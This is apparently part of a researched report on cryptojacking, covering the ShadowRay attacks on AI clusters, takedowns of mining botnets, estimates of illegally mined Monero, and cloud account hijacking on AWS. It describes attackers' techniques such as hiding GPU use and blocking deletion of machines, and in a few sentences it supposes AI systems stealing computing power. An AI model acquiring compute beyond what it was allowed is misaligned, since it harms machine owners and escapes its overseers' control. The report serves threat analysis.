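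Ray has the same weakness. It is an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines, and its control service runs jobs for anyone who can connect to it. Its developers intend Ray only for closed, trusted networks, so they don't consider this a flaw and haven't patched it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from Oligo Security, says that only a few thousand Ray servers were visible on the internet when the company exposed the first attacks in March 2024. By November 2025 there were more than 200,000. Some of those are decoys set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

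The newer campaign, by a group using the name IronErn440, may have begun in September 2024. Compromised clusters sent a test command to other Ray servers around the world. Any server that ran it contacted an address the attackers were watching, so they knew where to send the miner. Inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduling to start the miner on every machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a language model had probably written parts of the attack code, which contained the kind of explanatory notes that models add.

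The attackers looked for clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They hid the mining from Ray's own display, which showed the GPUs as idle, and limited the miner to about 60% of a cluster's capacity. One cluster they reached had more than a thousand active machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

The rental price of stolen GPUs measures the owner's loss, so it doesn't show that mining on them is the goldmine Lumelsky and Elbaz call it. Monero's puzzle suits GPUs so badly that the only GPU CoinCalculators lists for it would earn about half a cent an hour at late-2026 prices. The attackers later added a miner designed for GPUs and a wallet for another coin, Zano, which suggests that they were looking for a better use for the hardware.

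Clusters like these are built for running AI, unlike most of the servers that mining gangs had taken over before. Some of the compromised machines also held companies' own AI models, and one gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and data. A thief could have found both a model and the hardware to run it in the same place.

### Why takedowns did so little

According to *WannaMine* (Tkachenko, 2018), the worm's control servers were disabled soon after its discovery in October 2017, but it was active again by January. In September 2018, Serper found that some of its servers were still running more than a year after researchers had publicly named them. He wrote to the companies hosting them but had received no reply when he published.

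Proofpoint had more success against Smominru, using a sinkhole to cut off some of the infected machines. The mining pool also banned the gang's wallet after several days. The operators lost about a third of the botnet, but they registered new domains and kept mining to a new wallet at the same pool. By 2019 they had spread their files over more than 20 servers and kept many of the files on several servers at once, so losing one server did less damage.

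The Ray attackers recovered even faster. They distributed their malware through GitLab, a site where programmers store code, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025. Five days later they were using its competitor GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened another account within two hours.

The EternalBlue infections lasted because so many machines remained unpatched. Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Infections Persist* (2018) cites the antivirus company Avira, which found 300,000 machines being repeatedly infected a year and a half after Microsoft released its patch. In August 2019, a quarter of Smominru's victims were machines it had infected before. The gang made about 4,700 infections a day, or 146,000 over the month, but the log listed only 90,000 machines, probably because some were infected more than once. About 85% of the infections were on Windows 7 and Windows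 Server 2008, which were near the end of Microsoft's support.

Harpaz's explanation is that owners removed the malware without installing the patch. Sophos found another possible cause, that even a few components missed in a clean-up could download the rest again. Both are consistent with Sophos's estimates of the botnet's size, which were about 35,000 machines in late 2018 and 45,000 a year later. It was therefore growing again more than two years after the patch, and Avast's researchers found it still running in 2021.

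Avira had more success by disabling the vulnerable old version of SMB on about 14,000 computers a day. Afterward, it no longer saw the same machines reinfected. Ray's users have no patch to install, so each owner has to take the cluster off the open internet or protect it with a password.

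## How much did illegal miners earn, and how much Monero did they mine?

Proofpoint measured Smominru's income from a mining pool's public records. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the same kind of records to measure the income of all the mining malware they could collect. They estimated that by April 2019 criminals had mined about 741,000 XMR, worth nearly $58 million and equal to 4.37% of the Monero then in circulation.

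### From malware samples to payments

The researchers started with about 4.5 million malware samples, dating from 2007 to early 2019. The largest collections came from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and from Palo Alto Networks, the security company that Unit 42 belongs to. They generally kept a sample if at least ten antivirus programs flagged it and it behaved like a miner, for example by contacting a mining pool. That left about 1.2 million programs, of which about a million were miners and the rest were helpers that install or control them.

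The researchers looked for the identifiers that pools use to pay miners, searching both the programs' code and records of what the programs did on isolated test machines. They found 16,050 identifiers, mostly wallet and email addresses, in about 104,000 samples. Some pools list only the last week or month of payments, so the researchers looked up every wallet at all the main pools repeatedly from July 2018 to April 2019. They concentrated on Monero because the bitcoin wallets had received less than $5,000 from the pools the researchers could check.

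Gangs often use several wallets, so the researchers also grouped the samples into campaigns. Samples went into the same campaign if they paid the same wallet, came from the same installer or download address, or reached the pool through the same intermediary server. Two samples with no direct link could still share a campaign if other samples connected them. Some mining programs also do a little work for their developers as a donation, so the researchers left out 14 donation wallets to avoid linking unrelated gangs. They identified 11,387 campaigns and found Monero payments for 2,235 of them.

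Published totals from the study differ slightly. Threatpost reported 4.32% and $57 million in January 2019, based on an early version, and some tables in the final version add up to about 734,000 XMR and $56.6 million. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainties in the method.

### A few campaigns took most of the coins

Ten campaigns mined 441,305 XMR, more than the other 2,225 combined. The largest, labelled Freebuf after a web domain it used, mined 163,756 XMR in about three years, or 22% of the total for all campaigns. Its coins were worth about $20 million when the pools paid them out.

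Most campaigns earned very little. In Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's breakdown, 2,013 of the 2,235 campaigns with recorded payments, or 90%, made less than 100 XMR. They also write that 99% of campaigns made less than that, which may be a share of all 11,387 campaigns, including those with no recorded payments, although that would come to 98%. Unit 42's 2018 figures support the 90%. Of the 2,341 Monero wallets it found in malware, 244, or about 10%, had received 100 XMR or more.

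*Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2019) describes two smaller campaigns. SambaCry, which broke into Linux servers, mined 98 XMR in a month, worth $13,720 at the September 2017 price. Another program infected Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and mined 45 XMR ($6,300) in three months. Each Raspberry Pi computed 8 to 10 hashes per second, so the botnet's total of 2,400 hashes per second implies 240 to 300 machines. The paper's figure of 3,000 looks like an arithmetic error.

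Some operators probably stayed small on purpose. On the underground forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil read, users recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 machines so that it would last. At the rate Smominru's machines earned in early 2018, 2,000 machines would have made about $32 a day.

The campaigns that earned the most had usually lasted the longest:

| XMR mined | Campaigns | Lasted less than a year | Lasted two years or more |
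|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 70% | 2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11% | 31% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2% | 57% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 93% |

Nearly two-thirds of the campaigns lasted less than a year, and many stopped when Monero changed its mining algorithm. Eight of the 15 largest lasted four years, though.

Besides lasting longer, these campaigns benefited from starting early. All 15 had begun by 2016, and seven began in 2014, the year Monero launched, when few other miners were competing for the coins. More than half of the campaigns that earned under 100 XMR began in 2018, after competition had grown. A campaign that began in 2018 could not have matched the early ones just by staying undetected for as long, although 21 campaigns from that year still earned more than 100 XMR.

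The 15 largest campaigns also did more to hide. Four disguised their connections to mining pools behind their own web addresses, compared with 0.3% of the smallest campaigns, and three used intermediary servers, compared with 2.6%. This doesn't show that hiding caused their success, because the numbers are small and a gang that is already earning well can afford to take more care.

The typical campaign is a poor guide to how much computing power thieves can take. It was short and earned a few thousand dollars at most, while a handful of operators who controlled hijacked machines for years mined most of the coins. If AI systems ever steal computing power in the same pattern, an estimate based on the typical theft would miss most of the total.

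### What the count misses

In the conference version of the study, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil call their result "a reliable lower bound". The largest known gap is MinerGate, a pool that identifies users by email address and does not publish their payouts. The researchers found 4,980 email addresses that criminals had used there. The omission could be large, because more campaigns used email addresses than Monero wallets. But MinerGate also handled other coins, and nobody outside it can say what those accounts earned.

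The count also depends on having a sample of the malware. One campaign with only nine known samples mined 22,520 XMR, while another with about 12,000 samples did not make the top ten. Either those nine programs infected a great many machines or antivirus companies had missed most of the campaign's other programs. The count would leave out a gang whose malware nobody had caught, and also one that kept its wallet address on a private server instead of in the malware.

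Other errors would make the total too high. The researchers could not tell whether a criminal had also mined honestly into the same wallet, though they thought this unlikely. They may also have missed some donation wallets, which would matter only if a missed wallet had collected a lot.

The concentration figures are less certain than the total. The method could treat several gangs as one campaign if they paid the same unknown service to spread their malware, and it would count one gang as several campaigns if that gang kept its operations completely separate. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil set their grouping rules to avoid merging too much, but they don't claim that each campaign belongs to one person or gang.

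### What the coins were worth

Because Monero's price moved so much, the dollar total is less reliable than the number of coins. Where the researchers knew the date of a payment, they used that day's price, and for the rest they used an average of $54. Their $58 million works out at about $78 a coin. If the same coins had all sold at the $54 average, or at the $180 that Unit 42 used in mid-2018, the totals would have been:

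740,927 XMR × $54 ≈ $40 million

740,927 XMR × $180 ≈ $133 million

At the late-2026 price of about $394, they would be worth $292 million.

The differences between individual campaigns are even larger. One that was active from September 2014 mined 21,389 XMR, worth about $42,000 when the pools paid it. Another began in June 2016 and mined 22,520 XMR, worth about $5 million. Konoth and colleagues cite a campaign that earned 58,577 XMR with the Mal/Miner-C malware. Those coins were worth about $88,000 at the price when the campaign began, $1.50 a coin, and $8.2 million at the September 2017 price of $140.

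Nobody knows when the criminals sold. Konoth and colleagues thought it made sense for them to mine coins while they were easy to get and hold them until the price rose. But *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin* (Patringenaru, 2014) reports that most criminals who mined bitcoin a few years earlier sent their coins to exchanges within a few days. Researchers found this by tracing the coins through bitcoin's public ledger. If the Monero gangs sold as quickly, $58 million is close to what they received. The lower bound applies only to the number of coins, not to the dollars, because a gang that held its coins until after a crash would have made less than the study assumes.

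The $58 million is also income before costs. Konoth and colleagues cite a price of $67 a day for renting 10,000 infected machines, and calculate that they would earn at least $854 a day from Monero if every machine mined all the time and nobody else was using it. At the rates Proofpoint and Sophos measured for Smominru, 10,000 machines would have earned about $160 a day in early 2018 and $70 in December 2019. For a gang that had to rent its machines, the rent would have taken less than half of the 2018 income and nearly all of the 2019 income.

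### A second estimate from much the same malware

By mid-2018, Unit 42 had traced nearly 800,000 XMR to mining malware, about 5% of the Monero then in circulation. It valued this Monero at about $144 million in one place and $175 million in another.

The two estimates share much of their evidence, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Palo Alto Networks supplied 628,915 samples to Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, and Unit 42 had worked from 629,126. Nine of the ten wallets with the most Monero are the same on both lists. The estimates' agreement suggests that both teams read the pools' records correctly, but both could be missing malware that Palo Alto Networks never saw. Oddly, the later study found fewer coins, perhaps partly because it left out the donation wallets.

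Unit 42 also found that the wallets were together mining at about 19.5 million hashes per second, roughly 2% of the network, and earning about $30,000 a day. That 2% was well below their 5% share of all the coins mined up to then. Either malware's share had fallen as more people took up mining, or some gangs had moved to pools that Unit 42 could not see.

Both estimates exclude mining in web browsers. Malware mined an average of about 13,700 XMR a month over four and a half years, more than ten times what Rüth and colleagues saw the browser-mining service Coinhive earn in four weeks of 2018.

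### Earlier bitcoin botnets

The first study of this kind was *Botcoin*, presented in February 2014 by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, San Diego. They examined more than 2,000 pieces of malware from 2012 and 2013 and found that ten operations had earned at least 4,500 bitcoins over two years, worth $2.3 million to $2.7 million at the prices Patringenaru gives. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also cite 4,500 bitcoins, but their comparison table lists 14,979 for the same study, with no explanation of the difference.

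Here too, one operator took most of the money. According to the researchers' presentation slides, one botnet earned 3,000 bitcoins in a year, another earned 486 in a year, and a third earned 168 in three months.

At the height of bitcoin mining, 10,000 infected computers made about $100 a day, or one cent each. By early 2014, the same number made less than $10. Huang and colleagues show one botnet's daily income falling from $300 to $30. Alex Snoeren, one of the researchers, thought criminals had stopped building botnets just to mine bitcoin and were adding mining to botnets that already sent spam or attacked websites.

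In June 2014, The Register reported that the security company McAfee also thought a botnet could hardly profit from mining, partly because antivirus programs kept removing infected machines from it. This was true of bitcoin, but Monero had launched two months earlier. Seven of the 15 largest campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study began that year.

### How mining compared with spam and ransomware

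All the campaigns together earned $58 million over four and a half years, or about $13 million a year. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019), a study of extortion emails, cites an estimate that the owners of the spam botnet Cutwail made $1.7 million to $4.2 million in profit in about a year. Mining malware as a whole brought in three to eight times that profit each year.

Mining paid less per machine than spam. Smominru's $8,500 a day would have come to about $3.1 million over a year, in the same range as Cutwail's earnings, but Smominru had more than 526,000 infected machines, compared with about 121,000 internet addresses online each day for Cutwail. The true gap per machine is smaller, because not all of Smominru's machines were mining.

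Ransomware also earned more from each infection, at least at first. Konoth and colleagues cite research that found about 3% of victims paid, typically around $300, so the average infection brought in about $9. At 1.6 cents a day, a machine in Smominru would have needed about 18 months to earn that much, which is longer than most campaigns lasted.

### What has happened since 2019

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of mining malware's total earnings or its share of Monero since 2019. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* reports a sharp rise in illegal mining in 2023 that continued in 2024, but this measures activity rather than income. *Fake Installers to Monero*, from the security company Elastic, traces mining pool payments to a single gang active since late 2023. The gang's four known wallets had received a little over 27.88 XMR, which would be worth about $11,000 at late-2026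 prices. The gang also made money from another kind of online fraud.

Repeating the 2019 study would now be harder because of hidden mining pools, which are private servers that give out mining work without advertising themselves. In *Under the Dark*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) searched the internet for these servers and found 7,629 in 59 countries. In most mining through them, the malware doesn't contain the criminal's wallet address, so researchers have no address to look up at a public pool. Zhang and colleagues estimated that criminals could earn more than $1 million a year through these servers, with an average return of 2,750% on what they spent, but they did not estimate the income of all illegal miners.

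Monero's issuance rules limit how much criminals can mine. The 741,000 XMR they had mined by 2019 came from about 17 million coins issued in Monero's first five years. The network now issues about 158,000 a year, so criminals would need nearly five years to mine another 741,000 even if they mined every new coin. If malware still did 2% to 5% of the mining, which is only an assumption based on Unit 42's figures, its operators would earn about $1.2 million to $3.1 million a year at late-2026 prices. That is at most a quarter of the yearly average up to 2019, even though each coin is worth several times more.

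## How did coin prices and mining algorithms change the number of attacks?

A stolen machine's income from mining Monero is its share of the network's hash rate, multiplied by the number of coins issued and the price of a coin. Monero issues coins at a fixed rate, so a thief's income changes mostly with the price and with how much other computing power is mining.

If a coin's price doubles overnight, so does the income from every hijacked machine, and machines that weren't worth breaking into before become worth it. Attacks should therefore rise with the price. They should fall more slowly when the price drops, because a thief who has already broken in pays no electricity bill and has little reason to remove a miner that still earns something.

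The gain from a price rise should also wear off. Honest miners switch on more machines, which raises the network's hash rate and shrinks the thief's share. They stop when their coins barely cover their costs, so in the long run a thief earns from each stolen processor roughly what an efficient honest miner pays to run one, whatever the coin is worth. That adjustment can be slow. Monero's price reached a record $798.91 in January 2026, according to iProUP's *Monero cae 31% y queda lejos de su récord* (2026). By May the price had halved, but the network's hash rate was only about 14% below its January peak.

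Income can also drop to zero if the coin changes its mining algorithm and nobody updates the mining program, or if the coin stops paying miners.

### Did attacks follow the price?

Rising coin prices seemed to increase the number of attacks at first. According to *Cryptojacking*, by the antivirus company Symantec, Monero came close to $500 in December 2017 and January 2018, and rising prices were a main reason for the surge in attacks, along with the arrival of the browser miner Coinhive. Symantec blocked more than 8 million cryptojacking events in December 2017 and just under 5 million in July 2018 (Symantec, 2018). The monthly count had fallen to 3.5 million by December 2018, according to Symantec's *Cryptojacking Fluctuates Along with Cryptocurrency Values*.

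Symantec blocked 16 million cryptojacking events in 2017 and nearly 69 million in 2018, although the price fell for most of 2018. Coinhive launched only in September 2017, and December accounted for about half of that year's total. Comparing yearly totals with yearly prices would therefore suggest that attacks rose as the price fell, while the monthly figures suggest that the two fell together.

In 2021, Nick Biasini of Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, compared Monero's price since 2018 with the number of times Cisco's equipment had detected mining traffic on its customers' networks. Such traffic shows that a miner is running, not just that somebody tried to install one. Apart from a short drop in the price in early 2021, the two followed almost identical curves, and detections peaked when the price did. That price peak was $518, in May 2021, according to Asianet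 Newsable's *Monero Surges To Record High, Outperforming Bitcoin* (2026).

Biasini was surprised that there was so little delay, because criminals need time to build a mining operation. He thinks many of them switch to whatever is most profitable. Some of the traffic may instead have come from employees mining on office computers, who can start as soon as the price rises. A rule that detects mining traffic flags employees and criminals alike. Biasini also gives no correlation coefficient, so his evidence is only that two charts look alike.

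SonicWall, which sells firewalls mostly to smaller businesses, has counted attacks over a longer period, and its counts don't follow coin prices closely. SonicWall (2019) found that attacks peaked in September 2018, long after prices had. SonicWall's *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019) reports that June had the fewest attacks of any month in the first half of 2019, even though bitcoin reached its highest price of the year that month. Monero's price tends to follow bitcoin's.

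Later counts match coin prices even less well. Monero fell from $242 in November 2021 (finanzen.at, *Monero: Wie viel Anleger mit einem Investment von vor 5 Jahren verdient hätten*, 2026) to $170 two years later (finanzen.at, *So viel Gewinn hätte eine Investition in Monero von vor 3 Jahren*, 2026). Yet cryptojacking attempts rose 43% in 2022, to 139.3 million (SonicWall, 2023), and 659% in 2023, to 1.1 billion (Wolff, *Latest Threat Intelligence Navigates the Relentless Surge in Cybercrime*, 2024). The count then fell by 60% in the first half of 2024 (CIO&Leader, *SonicWall Report Details Exponential Increase in Overall Cyberattacks*, 2024).

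| Period | Detections | Monero's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 million (Symantec) | close to $500 in December |
| 2018 | 69 million (Symantec) | close to $500 in January, about $120 later in the year |
| January–June 2019 | 52.7 million (SonicWall) | in February, 85% lower than a year earlier |
| 2021 | about 97 million (SonicWall) | $518 in May, $242 in November |
| 2022 | 139.3 million (SonicWall) | no figure, but bitcoin fell to about a quarter of its 2021 peak |
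| 2023 | 1.1 billion (SonicWall) | $170 in November |
| January–June 2024 | down 60% (SonicWall) | about $150 |

The number of attacks rose about elevenfold between 2021 and 2023 while the coin price fell. Attacks then dropped by more than half while the price hardly changed.

According to DL News, SonicWall's researchers thought the fall in bitcoin's price might have contributed to the rise in attacks, because honest miners could no longer cover their costs and some sold their equipment. When honest miners leave a network, each thief's share of the coins grows. But machines built for bitcoin can't mine Monero, so selling them would have made no difference to Monero thieves. Even if falling income had driven out Monero's own honest miners, the thieves' larger share would have offset only part of that fall.

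SonicWall's other explanation, that criminals moved to quieter sources of income as ransomware became riskier, is more convincing. Its count of ransomware attempts fell from 623 million in 2021 to 493 million in 2022 and 318 million in 2023. Unit 42 similarly attributed the first wave of mining malware partly to higher coin prices, which had made mining more profitable than other criminal businesses. A criminal who controls a computer chooses among its possible uses, so mining can become more attractive even as the coin loses value, if the alternatives get worse faster. Still, a fall of about half in ransomware attempts seems too small to explain an elevenfold rise in mining.

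### What a detection counts

Much of the rise may come from the way security companies count. SonicWall's *2026 Cyber Protect Report* (2026) counts a "hit" every time a detection rule is triggered, including repeats from the same source, and a "tick" for each separate time interval in which a threat appeared. For the more serious intrusion attempts, hits rose by 20.8% in 2025 while ticks fell by 12.2%. Fewer than one in 200 detection rules produced 80% of the hits that SonicWall's customers saw.

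Those figures are for intrusions, but the cryptojacking count for 2023 was just as uneven across sectors. In its mid-year figures, SonicWall (2023) reported a 320-fold rise in attacks on schools and other educational customers and an 89-fold rise for government. Over the whole year, attacks on retailers fell by 72%. A change in the price of Monero would have affected the value of a shop's computers and a school's equally to attackers, so a few campaigns that kept trying the same networks are a likelier cause of the difference.

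Some hits involve no active thief. In the first half of 2019, one rule for detecting Coinhive's code produced 33.7 million of SonicWall's 52.7 million hits, although Coinhive had closed in March. SonicWall attributed this to hacked websites that nobody had cleaned up. Attempts that a firewall blocks also count as hits, even though the thief doesn't get the machine. A rise in hits can therefore mean more theft, better detection or more customers with firewalls.

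SonicWall warns against using its malware totals to judge risk, because they are a poor guide to the chance of an attack. It prefers the percentage of its sensors that recorded an attack. In 2022, California had more malware hits than any other US state but was among the ten with the lowest percentage.

Payments from mining pools are a better guide than attack counts to how much computing power thieves controlled, because pools pay only for completed work. The payments also show when individual campaigns stopped earning.

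### What happened when Monero changed its puzzle

Monero's developers changed its mining algorithm on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019. They wanted to keep out ASICs, which are chips built for one version of the algorithm and useless for the next. Honest miners only had to download new software, but a botnet operator had to update the program on every infected machine, and a criminal who had paid somebody else to install the miner might have to pay again. Until its program was updated, an infected machine kept running up the owner's electricity bill but earned the thief nothing, because the pool rejected its answers.

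Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil compared these dates with the activity of the 2,235 Monero campaigns whose payments they had traced. They report that about 72% of the campaigns had stopped at the April change, 89% at the October change and 96.5% at the March change. These percentages are cumulative, since otherwise only two or three campaigns would have been left at the end, and the researchers knew of at least a dozen that were still active in April 2019. About 617 campaigns were active after the first change, 239 after the second and 78 after the third.

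| XMR mined | Campaigns | Active after April 2018 | Active after October 2018 | Active after March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

The 72% figure overstates the effect of the April change, because it seems to include every campaign that had already ended by then, whatever the reason. The later figures may also overstate the effect. The researchers stopped collecting data in April 2019, only weeks after the third change, and they warn that some operators may simply have been slow to update.

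The end dates of the biggest campaigns are stronger evidence. Five of the ten highest-earning campaigns stopped in April 2018, after running for one and a half to three and a half years. Three of those five had started in September 2014, and their coins were worth less than $2 each, on average, when the pools paid them. These three kept going when Monero was nearly worthless and stopped in the month the puzzle changed, when a coin was worth well over $100, so the fall in price can't explain why they stopped. A plausible reason is that their operators had stopped looking after the infected machines, and the miners ran unattended until the new puzzle made their answers worthless.

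The algorithm changes determined when campaigns stopped earning, but the coin's price probably affected which operators started again. By February 2019 it had fallen 85% in a year. A gang with 2,000 machines, each earning 1.6 cents a day, as the Smominru botnet's machines did in early 2018, would have made about $5,800 in six months. At a price 85% lower, and with the same network hash rate, it would have made less than $900. Updating the machines, or paying to infect them again, might have been worthwhile for $5,800 but not for $900.

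Some campaigns did adapt. One that the researchers call USA-138 had infected machines at more than 13,000 internet addresses. It updated them in April and was still receiving payments after the October 2018 change. Freebuf, the largest campaign, earned much less after that October, but a pool had also banned two of its wallets that month.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest changing the mining algorithm more often and designing the changes to hurt botnets as well as ASICs. This works only because a coin's developers decide which calculations earn a reward. Someone who steals a computer to run an AI model doesn't need anyone to approve the calculation, so there is no equivalent way to make the machine useless to them.

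### RandomX

Monero switched to its current algorithm, RandomX, on 30 November 2019. RandomX kept out specialised chips well enough that Monero no longer needed a new algorithm every few months, so the gangs no longer had to update their infected machines that often.

Monero's community didn't expect RandomX to end illegal mining. In *Inside Monero's 'Last Ditch Effort' to Block Crypto Mining ASICs*, community member Ehrenhofer says it does not prevent cryptojacking. However, according to its documentation, RandomX makes mining malware much easier to detect, and a test program called RandomX Sniffer can spot it on Windows.

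The main effect was on which machines were worth stealing:

- **Browsers.** Web pages could no longer mine Monero, partly because RandomX relies on a way of rounding numbers that JavaScript and WebAssembly don't support.
- **Small devices.** A Raspberry Pi 3 manages 20 hashes per second on RandomX, compared with 5,770 for an Intel Core i9-9900K desktop processor. A botnet of 300 Pi 3s would therefore do about as much work as one of those desktop processors.
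- **Graphics processors.** Monero's previous algorithm had suited them reasonably well. RandomX favours ordinary processors, so a thief with stolen graphics processors had a reason to look for another coin.
- **Servers.** Efficient mining needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory and 2 megabytes of fast cache for each mining thread. Many servers have plenty of both, and they run all day.

The survey *SoK (2021)* cites security reports from 2020 that attackers were moving from personal computers to more powerful machines, and says they were using altered copies of XMRig, an open-source Monero miner. RandomX encouraged the move to more powerful machines but was probably not the only cause, since attackers who can get into a large server have always earned more there than on a laptop.

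### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum gave thieves a use for graphics processors, which could mine its coin, Ether, profitably long after ordinary processors couldn't. The Nebraska fraudster Charles Parks, for instance, mined Ether on cloud computers in 2021. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins as a deposit add the new blocks. Miners no longer received new coins, so thieves couldn't earn Ether by mining on stolen graphics processors, however high the coin's price.

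Honest miners with graphics processors faced the same problem and had to move to smaller coins or stop. As they moved to a coin, each machine mining it would have earned less, because more miners were sharing the same number of new coins. SonicWall's cryptojacking count still rose in both 2022 and 2023, as one would expect if most thieves were already using ordinary processors to mine Monero.

Ethereum's move away from mining matters more for newer thefts, such as the attacks on Ray clusters, where the stolen machines are often built for AI. Mining has since been a very poor use of such machines, so thieves have more reason to run AI models on them or sell access to others who want to.

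### Monero's price in 2025 and 2026

More than 73 exchanges stopped trading Monero in 2025 under pressure from regulators, according to Asianet Newsable. The price still rose to a record in January 2026, then fell by about 38% within a week (FXStreet, *Monero Price Forecast*). It reached its low for the year, $292.19, on 5 February (finanzen.net, *Monero: So lohnend wäre eine Investition von vor 1 Jahr gewesen*, 2026), but was back at $606.05 by 2 November (finanzen.at, *So viel Gewinn hätte eine Investition in Monero von vor 1 Jahr*, 2026). On 27 November it fell to about $415 after the exchange KuCoin said it would drop the coin (CryptoPotato, *Monero (XMR) Drops 15% Daily*, 2026), and three days later it was worth $394.

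The network's hash rate changed much less over the year. If it had stayed at October's 7.17 billion hashes per second, a thousand stolen desktop processors making 22,000 hashes per second each would have earned:

- about $1,060 a day at the January record
- about $390 a day three weeks later
- about $800 a day in early November
- about $520 a day at the end of November.

No gang could build and dismantle a botnet fast enough to follow swings like these. A gang that already had one could keep mining and hold its coins until the price rose. The quick response Biasini saw in 2021 would be easier to explain if criminals were starting miners on machines they had already broken into.

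Attack data for 2026 would have been a good test of the link between price and attacks, but SonicWall's latest annual report covers 2025. Its summary lists changes in malware, ransomware, intrusions and attacks on connected devices, but no figure for cryptojacking.

### When mining pays less

Attackers often keep mining when their income falls. Akamai followed one who had been active since at least June 2018 and earned an average of 300 XMR a year, worth about $45,000 at $150 a coin. The attacker kept mining through the 2018 crash, the record prices of 2021 and the fall that followed. Akamai points out that some incomes would be too small to justify the risk of arrest, but an attacker who doesn't pay for electricity can keep mining at very low prices.

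Switching to another coin has usually paid badly. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 150 campaigns that mined Electroneum, whose puzzle was then similar to Monero's. One of them, USA-138, had earned less than $5 in Electroneum, while its Monero was worth about $651,000. In 2019 SonicWall suggested that criminals might turn to other coins with private transactions, such as Dash or Zcash. But privacy wouldn't help much if specialised chips could mine those coins far faster than a hijacked computer.

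The third possibility is to use the same access for another crime, such as ransomware, and Biasini thought criminals might switch quickly if the price of Monero collapsed. Criminals also switch from ransomware to cryptojacking. Michael Crean, who runs SonicWall's managed security business, expects ransomware gangs under pressure from the police to look for less conspicuous ways to make money, and Wolff reads the cryptojacking figures as a sign that some criminals already have. Since 2024, people who steal cloud credentials have also been able to sell access to the AI models that the stolen accounts can run.

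## How were cloud accounts hijacked for mining, and how fast were they caught?

Infecting an office computer gives a thief one processor, but stolen cloud credentials let the thief keep ordering machines in the owner's name until the account reaches its quota or somebody shuts the thief out. The provider supplies the machines within minutes.

The thief's income still depends on how many machines are mining and for how long, but a single break-in can now supply hundreds of machines.

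In late 2025, thieves broke into customers' accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and set up groups of machines that initially totaled 280. If each machine had earned 2.2 cents an hour, as a fast desktop processor would mining Monero at late-2026 prices, together they would have made about $6 an hour, or $148 a day. One infected desktop would need 280 days of nonstop mining to earn $148.

### From a stolen password to thousands of processors

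AWS noticed a cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2 on 2 November 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it that December. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes the attack from the first login onwards.

The attackers started with working credentials for users who had almost full control of their accounts. AWS doesn't explain how they got these credentials, but people regularly publish keys by mistake in code they share on sites such as GitHub, as Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021) warn in *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users*.

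Next, the attackers looked up the account's quotas to see how many machines they could order. They also sent trial orders, which AWS checks against the user's permissions without starting a machine. Trial orders are free and attract less attention than starting a real machine.

The attackers then ordered as much computing power as they could. They started containers, sometimes in more than 50 clusters. The example order that AWS published asked for ten containers with 16 virtual processors (the unit in which clouds rent out processor time) each, so 50 clusters with that order would have had 8,000 virtual processors. The attackers also created 14 groups of machines, each of which started with 20 and could grow to 999. Some groups used machines at the normal price and others used discounted spare machines, because each kind has its own quota. When the groups had reached their limits, the attackers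 ordered more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

Some of the groups asked for machines with GPUs or chips designed for AI. Most hijacked servers have neither, but a thief with a cloud account can order machines that have them, if the account's quota allows it.

The miners were running within ten minutes of the attackers gaining access. They used the RandomVirel algorithm instead of Monero's RandomX, and the script that AWS examined ran on every processor core.

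Finally, the attackers tried to make the machines hard to remove. They turned on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so the owner had to turn it off for each machine before deleting it. This slows removal and can stop software that deletes suspicious machines automatically. The attackers also created a new user who could send email from the account, probably for phishing. Changing the stolen password would not have removed that user.

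AWS doesn't say how many accounts the attackers got into, how long the miners ran or what they earned. It reports that the container package with the miner had more than 100,000 downloads, but one machine can download a package many times.

### Tesla and TeamTNT

In an earlier, quieter case, the security company RedLock reported in February 2018 that Tesla had left a cluster's control panel open to the internet without a password. Intruders could see credentials for Tesla's AWS account there, but the mining RedLock found was running in Tesla's existing cluster. The intruders kept the processor load low, ran their own mining pool server and hid its address behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites.

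TeamTNT, active since late 2019, is the best documented of the cloud mining gangs, mainly because it talked so much in public. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, found little evidence that the gang was more than one person, probably a German man who called himself Hildegard. On Twitter he joked about security companies and claimed credit for attacks. Fuentes and colleagues add that he corrected researchers who blamed TeamTNT for other gangs' work. Some of his scripts contained notes offering victims free help to fix the security hole he had used.

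TeamTNT began by installing Monero miners on servers running Redis, a database program that many owners leave open to the internet. It moved on to exposed services that start containers, and then to whole clusters and AWS accounts. In its best-known campaign, Chimaera, it allegedly took over more than 10,000 systems and managed them from a single control panel.

TeamTNT also searched the machines it had broken into for cloud credentials. Fuentes and colleagues were unsure why, but thought it would use them in later campaigns or sell them. Lang believes TeamTNT wanted to use them to order more machines for mining, if it had the skill. Neither describes it ordering any, so TeamTNT may never have got as far as the attackers of 2025.

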